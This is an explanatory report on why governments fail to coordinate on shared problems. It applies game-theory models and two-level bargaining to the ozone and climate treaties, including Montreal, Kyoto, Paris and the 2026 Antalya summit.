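# Why governments fail to coordinate on global problems, from climate and pandemics to nuclear weapons and advanced AI

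## What it means for governments to fail to coordinate

International coordination means separate governments acting together on a problem none of them can solve alone. Climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons are standard examples, and many researchers now add advanced AI. The term covers AI systems near or beyond the capability of today's strongest, including hypothetical ones that surpass people at nearly all mental work. Governments often agree that a global problem is serious, negotiate over it for years, and end up with no agreement or with one that changes little.

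Governments sometimes fail to coordinate because one of them is insincere. But economists and political scientists have described several ways in which every government can mean what it says and still end up with a result that none of them wanted. Distinguishing between these matters because a remedy for one may be useless against another.

Governments fail to coordinate when they end up with an outcome that all or nearly all of them like less than another they could have reached together. If a government prefers things as they are, the lack of a deal is an ordinary conflict of interest, with no missed gain for better diplomacy to recover.

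A government acts in good faith if it wants to achieve the shared aim and would keep its part of a deal if the others kept theirs. Its speeches are weak evidence of either. Its spending, the inspections it accepted, and its record of compliance in years when its partners complied are better evidence. A government that refuses to move first can still be acting in good faith, because it may be willing to comply if the others do.

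Governments face these problems without a common authority above them, a condition scholars call anarchy. Inside a country, a court can order a factory to stop polluting and the police can enforce the order. Between countries, a treaty binds the states that join it, but a state that dislikes the terms can usually stay out or leave. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders on matters of peace, but any of its five permanent members can veto a substantive decision. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) argued that, for shared goods, a decentralised system may be unable to sustain the outcome that is best for everyone, and that it certainly cannot in a dilemma played only once.

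### Five barriers

Free-riding means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. A country that keeps burning coal gets the same cooler climate as the neighbours who paid to stop. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) point out in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that cooperation on trade is less vulnerable to free-riding than cooperation on climate change. A government can close its market to a partner that cheats on trade, but it cannot keep a polluter from enjoying a stable climate.

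A government that doesn't want to free-ride may still hold back because acting alone would hurt it too much. This is an assurance problem, in which each side will cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will, and otherwise holds back. For example, two rivals may both be willing to scrap a missile, but each keeps its own because it fears the other will do the same.

Governments can also face a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it once circumstances or power change. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement on climate change under President Biden and withdrew again under President Trump, so anyone weighing an American climate promise also has to consider what the next president might do.

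In a distribution conflict, governments agree on the aim but dispute who bears the burden and who benefits. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a clear case from before the 1978 Bonn economic summit. All sides conceded that the world economy was in serious trouble, but the Americans blamed tight German and Japanese budgets, while the Germans complained about how much oil America imported.

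Decision rules can also cause coordination to fail. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member formally objects, so one government can block what all the others want. The Doha round of world trade talks is the usual example. In *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, a 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, the political scientist Miles Kahler lists its failure among the disadvantages of deciding by consensus in large groups.

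Real negotiations tend to meet several of these barriers in turn. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled them as two linked phases. An arms or environmental treaty can always be arranged in many ways, so states first bargain over which version to adopt, and only then face the temptation to cheat on it. If states expect to deal with one another for a long time, they have more reason to keep an agreement, since by cheating they would lose years of future cooperation. But they also have more reason to bargain hard, since they will live with the terms for just as long.

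### Two games and a threshold

Two tables from game theory show exactly how temptation and mistrust differ. The numbers are one side's payoffs, where higher is better, and the other side faces the same table.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The payoffs here come from *The Stag Hunt* by the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001).

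| Prisoner's dilemma | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 4 | 2 |

In either column, a government gets one point more by defecting. Both sides therefore defect and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A government with these payoffs fails the test of good faith because, although it wants the shared result, it would break its word to a partner that was keeping its own. These payoffs therefore can't explain why well-meaning governments still fail to coordinate. A good part of the explanation is the assurance problem, which Skyrms sets out through Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer together or a hare alone.

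| Assurance problem | Other side cooperates | Other side plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Play safe | 3 | 3 |

Neither government is tempted to cheat, because if the other cooperates, cooperating is the best reply. But a government that cooperates alone gets 0. Suppose a government thinks the chance that its partner will cooperate is *p*. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 4*p*, while playing safe guarantees 3, so cooperation is worth the risk only if *p* is above 75%. A government that is 70% sure of its partner expects 2.8 from cooperating, so it stays out, however much it wants the deal. A partner that wants the deal just as much and is just as unsure stays out too.

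The 75% threshold depends on these payoffs. If the payoff for cooperating alone falls from 0 to −12, as it might for a state that disarms while its rival does not, the required confidence rises to about 94%. This is one reason security agreements are harder to reach than their shared benefit would suggest.

Repeated interaction can make cooperation worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee it. Skyrms takes the prisoner's dilemma above and supposes that after each round there is a 60% chance of another. Each side can either cooperate until the other defects and then never cooperate again, or defect every time. Two sides that both follow the retaliating strategy can expect a total of 7.5 each. Defecting against a retaliator brings 4 in the first round and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 7, so cooperating is better against a retaliator. But two constant defectors can expect 5 each,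 and a retaliator who meets one can expect only 4, so defecting is still the safe choice unless a side is about 67% confident that the other will cooperate. In Skyrms's reading, the prospect of future rounds turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem without solving the problem of cooperation. With these payoffs, if the chance of another round falls below one half, defecting is again the better choice whatever the other side does.

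### Seeing a breach and answering it

The retaliating strategy also depends on a side being able to see a breach and respond to it. Verification is how parties check whether others are keeping an agreement, and enforcement is how they punish or reverse a breach. Parties have one without the other more often than one might expect. For example, satellite images may clearly show that a state is building something it promised not to build, but the other parties may have no acceptable way to stop it.

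*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, a paper on drug-resistant infections, compares the different ways international agreements get members to keep their commitments. World Trade Organization members exchange concessions, and a member that thinks another has broken its commitments can bring a claim through the dispute settlement system. Enforcement there rests on reciprocity, because each side has something the other wants to keep. Human rights treaties can't rely on reciprocity, because a government that mistreats its own citizens takes nothing from other governments that they could withhold in return. These treaties rely instead on reporting, monitoring and individual complaints. In disarmament, a single country that cheats can endanger everyone, so independent inspection matters most.

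Inspection can raise a government's confidence in its partner above the 75% at which cooperating becomes its best choice. An increase from 70% to 80%, for example, would change that choice without changing the payoffs. A commitment problem is harder to solve through inspection, because the parties are worried about a future breach. Enforcement is also limited when the violator is one of the nine states that possess nuclear weapons, because other states cannot safely use force against it.

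### Promises that fail at home

So far this report has treated each government as a single player. Putnam's article is the classic argument against doing so. He describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign counterparts at one table and faces the legislators, ministries, interest groups and party colleagues whose support the leader needs at the other. A deal has to be acceptable at both. Putnam uses "ratification" broadly, for any domestic decision needed to endorse or carry out the agreement, with or without a formal vote. Ratification need not be democratic. In Japan in 1930, for example, the military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty.

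Putnam defines a country's win-set as all the possible agreements that would gain the necessary support at home in a yes-or-no vote. Two governments can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap. In the years before the Falklands war, British and Argentine negotiators produced several tentative agreements, but each was rejected in London or Buenos Aires for domestic reasons.

A government defects voluntarily when it breaks a promise because it gains by doing so, and involuntarily when it cannot keep a promise because ratification failed. The payoff tables do not capture this distinction. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a way of valuing imports for customs duty, but Congress did not approve the change. Prime Minister Sato of Japan could not keep a promise he had made to President Nixon about textiles. In the mid-1980s,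 German officials hesitated to coordinate economic policy with Washington because they doubted that the Reagan administration could push through a cut in the budget deficit, "no matter how well-intentioned the president".

Involuntary defection makes it hard to judge whether a government acted in good faith. A leader who never meant to comply can blame the legislature, and Putnam concedes that outsiders may not be able to tell the difference. Looking constrained also helps negotiators, who can refuse concessions by saying that they would never pass at home. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty had to satisfy sixty-seven senators.

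Domestic politics can also make agreement possible, as it did at the Bonn summit. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan to new efforts to reach 7% growth, and President Carter to end price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980. In each country, a faction inside the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but had been losing the argument until foreign pressure changed the outcome. Carter kept his promise, somewhat late, even though Germany and Japan had irreversibly carried out their parts more than six months earlier and a simple reading of the prisoner's dilemma would predict that he would renege. American oil prices reached world levels by October 1981. Putnam attributes Carter's decision to the political and diplomatic damage that breaking the promise would have caused.

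Domestic limits on leaders also make their promises more believable. Leeds, Mosley and colleagues (2025) note in *The Future of Global Governance and World Order* that accountability to a broad public and institutional checks make foreign policy more consistent, which helps a state make credible commitments. Other governments have less reason to rely on agreements signed by leaders who have removed such checks.

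### What happens when the numbers grow

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, while a thousand people can hardly do it at all. The more participants a project needs, the more likely it is that at least one will fail to do its part. Suppose a project succeeds only if every state does its part, and each state is 95% reliable, independently of the others. With *n* states, the chance of success is 0.95 to the power *n*, which falls as *n* grows.

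| States that must all comply | Chance that all do |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 20 | about 36% |
| 193 (the membership of the UN) | about 0.005% |

Together with the assurance table, this means that cooperation can fail with far fewer than 193 governments. A government that needs to be 75% confident that all its partners will cooperate can work with five partners who are each 95% likely to do so, because the chance that all five cooperate is 77%. With six partners, the chance drops to 74%, so the government chooses the safe option and the project fails even though every member is highly reliable.

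This calculation is much too pessimistic as a forecast for real treaties. It assumes that a single defection makes a treaty fail, which is true of few global problems. If a treaty needs only 180 of the 193 states to comply, the same 95% reliability gives a success rate of about 89%. The calculation also treats the states' decisions as independent, but governments watch one another, and a large state that ratifies often brings others along. If all 193 always made the same choice, the chance of success would be 95%. Economists use separate formal models to study how many states will join a treaty in the first place.

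A consensus rule, however, requires unanimity even when fewer countries could solve the underlying problem. If each of 193 members has only a 1% chance of objecting to a text, independently of the others, the text has about a 14% chance of passing.

The third doubtful assumption is that reliability stays fixed, and there is experimental evidence on this point. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) surveys laboratory games in which people do best if they all take a risk. In the best-known of these, each player picked a number from 1 to 7, and earnings depended on the player's own number and the lowest one in the group. Each player earned 1.30 if everyone picked 7 and 0.70 if everyone picked 1, but a player who picked 7 while somebody else picked 1 got 0.10. Groups of 14 to 16 people quickly fell to the worst of the seven stable outcomes. Pairs reached the best one when they played repeatedly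 with the same partner, but not when partners changed.

Later experimenters found many ways to help larger groups coordinate. Letting players talk beforehand helped, even when talking was free and nothing they said was binding. Groups also did better when they played more rounds or could see what others chose. Another method was to start with a small group that cooperated and add members slowly, which worked if the newcomers knew the group's history. Devetag and Ortmann concluded that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

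The second half of that conclusion goes beyond what the experiments show. All players in the number game agreed on which outcome was best and earned the same from it, so they had no reason to argue over shares. They also didn't have to win a vote at home. The survey itself notes that researchers in this field have paid little attention to how well their results generalize. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that many parties can overcome mistrust through talk, observation and patience, as long as mistrust is the only obstacle.

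### Gridlock, and the turn to smaller groups

In Kahler's account of international institutions in 2026, many governments insist on forums that include everyone, because the alternative is to leave decisions to a few powerful states. Such forums rely on consensus, which brings delay and deadlock. The institutions also adjust slowly to the rise of new economic powers, since a larger vote for one country usually means a smaller one for another. These complaints are old, but Kahler thinks the behaviour of the major powers has changed. Their leaders have concentrated foreign policy in their own hands and in small circles of loyalists, which makes policy volatile and promises less credible. He thinks the main danger used to be free-riding and is now the active dismantling of the existing order.

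The shift matters for any test of good faith. A free-rider wants the shared good and hopes others will provide it, but a government that is dismantling an institution may not want the good at all, in which case the failure is no longer one of coordination. Kahler's case against consensus is also less clear-cut than it first looks. A consensus rule can reveal a conflict of interest without causing it, and a majority vote in Geneva would not have made any government open its farm markets against its will. Scholars also disagree about how deep the present damage goes. The fifteen essays that Leeds and colleagues introduce range from forecasts of major change to a prediction that world trade will return to a largely rules-based system.

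A more hopeful view is that cooperation is moving to smaller, often informal coalitions. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2026* (2026) tracks 41 measures and found the overall level steady, even though peacekeeping activity, multilateral resolutions and health aid had each fallen by more than 20% between 2019 and the end of 2024. It argues that these coalitions are filling the gaps. For example, 14 economies launched the Future of Investment and Trade Partnership in September 2025 to try out practical cooperation on trade. Countries are also still making global agreements. After two decades of negotiation, the High Seas Treaty reached the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force in January 2026, without having to wait for every country to ratify it.

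The steady total calls for some caution because it includes flows of data, services and capital, which can grow without any government giving up anything for a common purpose. The Forum itself reports that cooperation is strongest where clear national interests, often economic ones, already tie countries together. Every measure of peace and security was below its level before the COVID-19 pandemic. Kahler looks to middle-sized powers, regional bodies and networks of officials for much of the cooperation on other problems, but he considers the major powers indispensable to nuclear arms control.

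## Ozone and climate: why one treaty worked and the other fell short

In 1987 governments signed a treaty to protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1992 they signed another to limit climate change. In theory, both problems give governments a reason to free-ride, and Barrett wrote that both resemble a prisoner's dilemma in their simplest form. But governments have since ended nearly all production of the chemicals that damage ozone most, while greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were about as high as they have ever been.

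Much of the difference comes down to what each state gains and loses by taking part. A small model makes this precise.

### How large a treaty can grow if nobody can enforce it

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how much a treaty can achieve if no outside authority can enforce it. Such a treaty has to be stable by itself, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. His later work includes a simpler version of this analysis that needs only three numbers.

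Suppose each of *N* identical states can either cut its emissions or not. A cut costs the state that makes it *c* and gives every state, including that one, a benefit *b*. Assume that *b* is less than *c*, so no state gains by cutting alone, and that *c* is less than *Nb*, so the world gains from each cut. If *m* states cut, each of them gets *mb* − *c*, and each of the others gets *mb*.

Suppose *k* states form a treaty and decide together whether to cut. Each gets *kb* − *c* if they all cut and 0 if none do, so cutting is worthwhile for the group only if *kb* is at least *c*. The stable treaty is the smallest group that meets this condition.

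If a state leaves the smallest worthwhile group, the remaining members are too few to gain from cutting, so they stop too. The state that left gets 0, when it could have had *kb* − *c* by staying. If a state leaves a larger group, the remaining members still do better by cutting than by stopping, so they continue. The state that left saves *c* and loses only *b*, the benefit of its own cut, so it gains *c* − *b*. An outsider that joined a treaty that already had enough members would lose the same amount.

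Two examples with 100 states and *b* = 1 show what this means in practice.

| | Each cut costs 2.5 | Each cut costs 59.5 |
|---|---|---|
| States that join | 3 | 60 |
| Payoff to each member | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payoff to each outsider | 3 | 60 |
| Payoff to each state if all 100 cut | 97.5 | 40.5 |
| Total gain, out of the possible total | 292.5 of 9,750 (3%) | 2,430 of 4,050 (60%) |

The treaty attracts fewer members when cooperation is worth more. When cuts are cheap, three states are enough to make cutting worthwhile for the group, so the other 97 can safely leave it to them. When cuts are expensive, it takes sixty. The forty outsiders then get a payoff of 60 each, more than the 40.5 they would get if everyone cooperated, so they don't want the treaty to grow. Strictly speaking, the sixty-member treaty isn't a coordination failure, because those forty states prefer it to full cooperation.

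Retaliation sustained cooperation between two players in Skyrms's example, but it works badly among a hundred. Suppose all 100 states are cutting at a cost of 2.5 each and one of them stops. The other 99 could threaten to stop too, but each would give up a payoff of 96.5 to punish one cheat. They would be better off forgiving it, and the cheat knows this. Barrett's 1994 paper includes a second model, an endlessly repeated game that allows only punishments the punishers would not prefer to call off. He concluded from both models that such treaties can do little to improve matters when many countries share the resource.

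A treaty of all 100 states is stable if its members impose a large enough trade penalty on outsiders. Suppose the members close their markets to outsiders, and each outsider loses *t* as a result. A member that leaves a large treaty then gains *c* − *b* − *t*, which is zero or less if *t* is at least *c* − *b*. The penalty therefore has to be at least 1.5 when a cut costs 2.5, and at least 58.5 when it costs 59.5.

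The penalty also depends on how many states impose it. Suppose each member's restrictions cost an outsider 0.05. If cuts cost 2.5, joining becomes worthwhile once 30 states have joined, and each new member raises the penalty for those still outside. Trade restrictions can thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, in which states join if they expect enough others to. If cuts cost 59.5, the same restrictions could never work, because even 99 members would cost the last outsider only 4.95.

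The model is heavily simplified, with identical states that cut emissions fully or not at all and can't pay one another to join. The ozone negotiators succeeded largely because real states differ and some could pay others to join.

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foams because these gases are stable and don't burn. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. At first it required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in industrial countries and by 2010 in developing countries.

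The United States had little reason to free-ride. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion. Most of the benefit was the value it placed on preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the agency still expected benefits of nearly $1.4 trillion. Estimates over such a long period are rough, but even if the agency had overstated the benefit of acting alone fiftyfold, it would still have exceeded the cost. In the model's terms, *b* was greater than *c*, so the country would have gained from making the cuts regardless of what others did, and its compliance is weak evidence of good faith.

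Britain and France, whose chemical companies exported CFCs, resisted deep cuts during the negotiations. Their main argument was cost, and it weakened as companies developed substitutes. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. A company with a substitute to sell gains from a worldwide ban on the older, cheaper product, so part of the industry that had opposed regulation now had a reason to support it.

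The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, then exports to them, and later imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty stood to lose both suppliers and customers. The threat was believable because the bans benefited the countries that imposed them, by keeping production from moving abroad and undercutting their own firms. The restrictions were narrow. Members considered extending them to goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics, and decided in 1993 that this was impractical.

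Nobody can say exactly how much the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions achieved. Members rarely have to carry out a threat that works, so its effect is hard to observe. It is also hard to separate from the effects of the substitute chemicals and funding that accompanied the restrictions.

The money mattered most for poorer states. China and India used few CFCs per person in 1987 but expected to use far more as their citizens bought refrigerators, and neither signed. In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got about ten more years to comply. In the model, paying a state *c* − *b* to join has the same effect on its choice as a penalty of *c* − *b* for staying out. Someone has to fund these payments, however,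 and the richest states gained so much from the ozone treaty that they could afford to pay for others.

The protocol's members also don't need consensus to speed up the phase-out of a chemical it already covers. If they can't all agree, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrial members. The decision then binds every member without a new round of ratification.

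Governments have broken the rules on a serious scale at least twice. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The other members responded mainly with money tied to a schedule for closing the factories, and Russia stopped making CFCs in 2000. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. Scientists had found the breach by measuring the air, so they didn't need permission to enter a factory. Because China chose to act, the other members never had to force it to comply.

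The Montreal Protocol is one of the few treaties that every state has ratified, as the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) noted in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The ozone layer is recovering slowly. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010.

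The following year's hole was much bigger, reaching 10.5 million square miles on 18 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, or NOAA (2026), attributed the greater ozone loss to the weather and considered the long-term recovery still on track. A single season is therefore poor evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. Scientists estimated in 2022 that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if governments kept their current policies, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*.

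Space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to research that Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes. Factories use the leaking chemicals as raw material for other products, and the Montreal Protocol exempts that use from its phase-out.

### Kyoto: binding limits for some

The 1992 climate convention set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did, but only for industrial countries, which together had to bring their emissions about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. China, India and other developing countries had no limits. They argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and could better afford to fix it, a principle that rich countries had accepted in 1992. The two groups have been in a distribution conflict ever since over how far that principle should excuse fast-growing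 economies.

In July 1997, before negotiators met in Kyoto, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to none that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that would seriously harm its economy or that set no limits for developing countries in the same period. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. In Putnam's terms, the agreement was outside the American win-set from the start, as all the negotiators could have known.

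The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the American costs and benefits of the two treaties in a 2007 article. For Kyoto he used estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who expected the protocol to cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Economists have since raised their estimates of climate damage considerably, so the gap would be smaller today. But it would have to shrink enormously before Kyoto looked like Montreal, where the United States expected to gain even by acting alone.

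Kyoto had a penalty, but members could easily avoid it. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. But a country's target for that next period required its consent, and it was free to leave the treaty. Canada withdrew in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target, and faced no penalty.

All 36 countries that took full part in the treaty met their targets for the first period, although nine needed credits for cuts made elsewhere (Shishlov et al., 2016). This is some evidence of good faith, but the targets were not very demanding. Industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed after 1990, so several countries were far below their limits before they did anything. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, called the limits too generous and argued that tightening them would not help unless the treaty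 also enforced participation and compliance. In the model, tighter limits raise *c*, which increases the reward for leaving.

Emissions grew fastest in countries without emissions limits. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), world emissions rose by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, which adds up to an increase of about half.

### Paris: everyone in, at a level each chooses

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped negotiated limits. Each government sets its own target in a pledge called a nationally determined contribution. It must submit a new pledge every five years and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to hit the target. A committee reviews compliance but cannot punish anyone.

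The Paris Agreement is better suited to an assurance problem, in which governments hold back because they doubt one another, than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government loses more than it gains by cutting emissions. Publishing pledges, reporting on them and raising them every five years should build confidence among governments that doubt one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, governments can all pledge what they would have done anyway and honestly report that they did it. Nearly every state joined, as one would expect in either case, so the high membership doesn't show which problem governments face.

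The design also let President Obama join without a Senate vote, and so let later presidents leave without one. President Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020. President Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. In *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which compares pledges with goals each year, estimated that the American exit would cancel about 0.1°C of the improvement in that year's warming projections. The estimate doesn't include any effect on what other governments are willing to promise, and that effect may be larger.

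In October 2026 UNEP announced that the world could no longer limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. UNEP now measures pledges against paths on which warming passes 1.5°C and returns to that level by 2100. The figures here come from its *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) and show emissions cuts from 2025 levels.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Current pledges, if governments carry them out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
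| Path that stays below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Path that returns to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

Even if governments meet all their pledges for 2035, including those that depend on conditions such as foreign aid, annual emissions will be 6 billion tons too high for the 2°C path and 16 billion too high for the 1.5°C path. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2025, slightly less than in 2024, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether emissions have stopped growing. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tons, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

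The shortfall is mostly due to pledges that are too small, rather than to broken promises. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives UNEP's projections for warming by 2100 as 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments carry out their latest pledges in full. Keeping every pledge would therefore reduce warming by only 0.2°C, and the world would still be 0.6°C above the 2°C mark. This fits Barrett's argument that governments can easily comply with a treaty that requires little of them.

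Projections have nevertheless improved since governments adopted the Paris Agreement. *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* puts the earlier projections at 3 to 3.5°C of warming. The agreement's contribution is hard to isolate because clean energy also became much cheaper over the same years. The method of calculation also changes between reports. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* explained that a new method accounted for a third of the 0.3°C drop in UNEP's 2025 projections.

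### The Antalya summit

The members of the climate convention meet every year and decide by consensus, because they never adopted a voting rule. Their 2026 meeting, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ran two days over, which made it the longest in the history of the talks. It ended on 22 November without agreement on its main political text, the Antalya Pact.

The governments that blocked the pact were among those that wanted more action. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the text in the final hours. The text did not clearly refer to curbing fossil fuels or to increasing climate finance, the money rich countries provide to help poorer ones cut emissions and adapt. Many developing countries complained about the lack of progress on finance and about indecision over a proposed $120 billion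 target for adaptation.

The Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries, blames the EU for the pact's collapse. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for the group in *'Antalya Pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, reported that the EU had threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a "transition away from fossil fuels". They wrote that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weaknesses on finance, but that many could not accept the EU's demand. Each side was therefore ready to refuse the other's version. Both wanted less warming but disagreed over who should give up what and who should pay. A majority vote would not have settled that dispute, just as it would not have settled the one over farm markets in the Doha round.

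The collapse probably made little direct difference to emissions, because the pact would not have set limits for anyone. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that delegates agreed on 36 other agenda items, including a new board for a fund that helps poorer countries adapt. They postponed several more central questions, such as what national pledges should contain, and failed to reach consensus on an item about how the convention makes decisions.

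### Do treaties usually work?

Ozone and climate are only two cases. "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", a 2022 paper by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, is the broadest review so far, and its title is its main finding.

The team pooled studies of treaties the way medical researchers pool clinical trials. Over a ten-year project, it searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effect, according to Hoffman's own account for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to combine, according to the Nautilus interview *Do international treaties work?* Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights and other subjects mostly did not.

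The team also compared treaties by design and found that enforcement mechanisms were the only feature within negotiators' control that showed potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise governments to use these mechanisms. A 2016 plan for a related review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already proposed comparing treaties by policy field and by means of enforcement, including fines and public shaming. This early planning helps because researchers who choose their comparisons in advance are less likely to mistake a chance pattern for a real one.

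The results fit the model well, since trade treaties have built-in penalties and most environmental treaties have none. But the review can't show that adding penalties to a climate treaty would make it work. Governments choose which treaties to enforce, and they may well choose those they already expected to keep. They also tend to sign treaties about problems that are getting worse, which can make a treaty look harmful when it isn't. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* noted a reported finding that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had probably increased child labour. Comparing countries that joined at different times can produce such a result even if the treaty did no harm.

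The review covers only treaties that researchers had studied quantitatively, out of more than 250,000 worldwide. Its average also doesn't show how well the best treaties work. The Montreal Protocol, for example, is an environmental treaty that few people would call a failure.

### Changing the payoffs

If climate treaties fall short because *c* is greater than *b* for most states, a solution has to add a penalty, raise *b* or lower *c*. Researchers have proposed all three.

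In a 2015 article, Nordhaus proposed adding a penalty through a "climate club", whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulation of 15 countries and regions, no stable group cut emissions by much without a tariff, but a small tariff led a large group to join and make deep cuts. Higher carbon prices needed higher tariffs to hold the group together. The same *c* − *b* rule applies here, with estimates of real economies in place of identical states.

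The simulation leaves out retaliation, however. Nordhaus wanted governments to change trade law so that outsiders could not lawfully retaliate, but that would itself require an international agreement. Barrett doubted in 2008 that governments would carry out trade threats strong enough to matter, or that other countries would accept them as legitimate. The ozone restrictions covered one family of chemicals and a few products, but fossil fuels go into almost everything countries trade. A broad tariff would therefore also hurt consumers and exporters in the countries that imposed it.

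The closest existing policy to a Nordhaus club is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which puts a carbon price on imports such as steel, cement and fertiliser. It is milder because it charges for the carbon in particular products and does not penalise a country for staying out. Developing countries still objected to it at Antalya as a unilateral trade measure, according to Chatterjee and Kung.

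Barrett preferred to split the problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases and sectors. Governments did this for one group of gases in 2016, when they adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These substitutes for CFCs spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and limiting them could avoid up to about half a degree of warming by 2100. Governments could rely on the fund, trade restrictions and substitute manufacturers that had made the original treaty work, but they have no such existing arrangement for coal and oil.

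In work published in 2009 and 2010, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom questioned whether the world should wait for a global treaty and argued for a "polycentric" approach, in which cities, regions, companies and countries all act at their own level. The model counts only the benefit of a stable climate, but a city that replaces diesel buses also gets cleaner air, and a household that insulates its roof pays less for heating. These local benefits raise *b*, in some cases above *c*, so some cuts are worth making whatever anyone else does. People who deal with one another directly also find it easier to build trust and notice cheating. Ostrom had spent decades documenting villages and fishing communities that managed shared resources without a central authority.

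Antalya offers some support for this view. Around 80 countries signed a pledge there to get 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035, and coalitions of countries promoted plans for moving away from fossil fuels, Carbon Brief reported. *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31* (Paul, 2026) describes efforts on oceans and mountain regions that gained support even as the main talks broke down. But a voluntary pledge is easy to sign. Ostrom herself listed free-riding among the weaknesses of her approach, along with leakage, in which factories move to places with looser rules. Emissions rose in 124 countries over the past decade, which suggests that local benefits have so far been too small to bring emissions down in most of the world.

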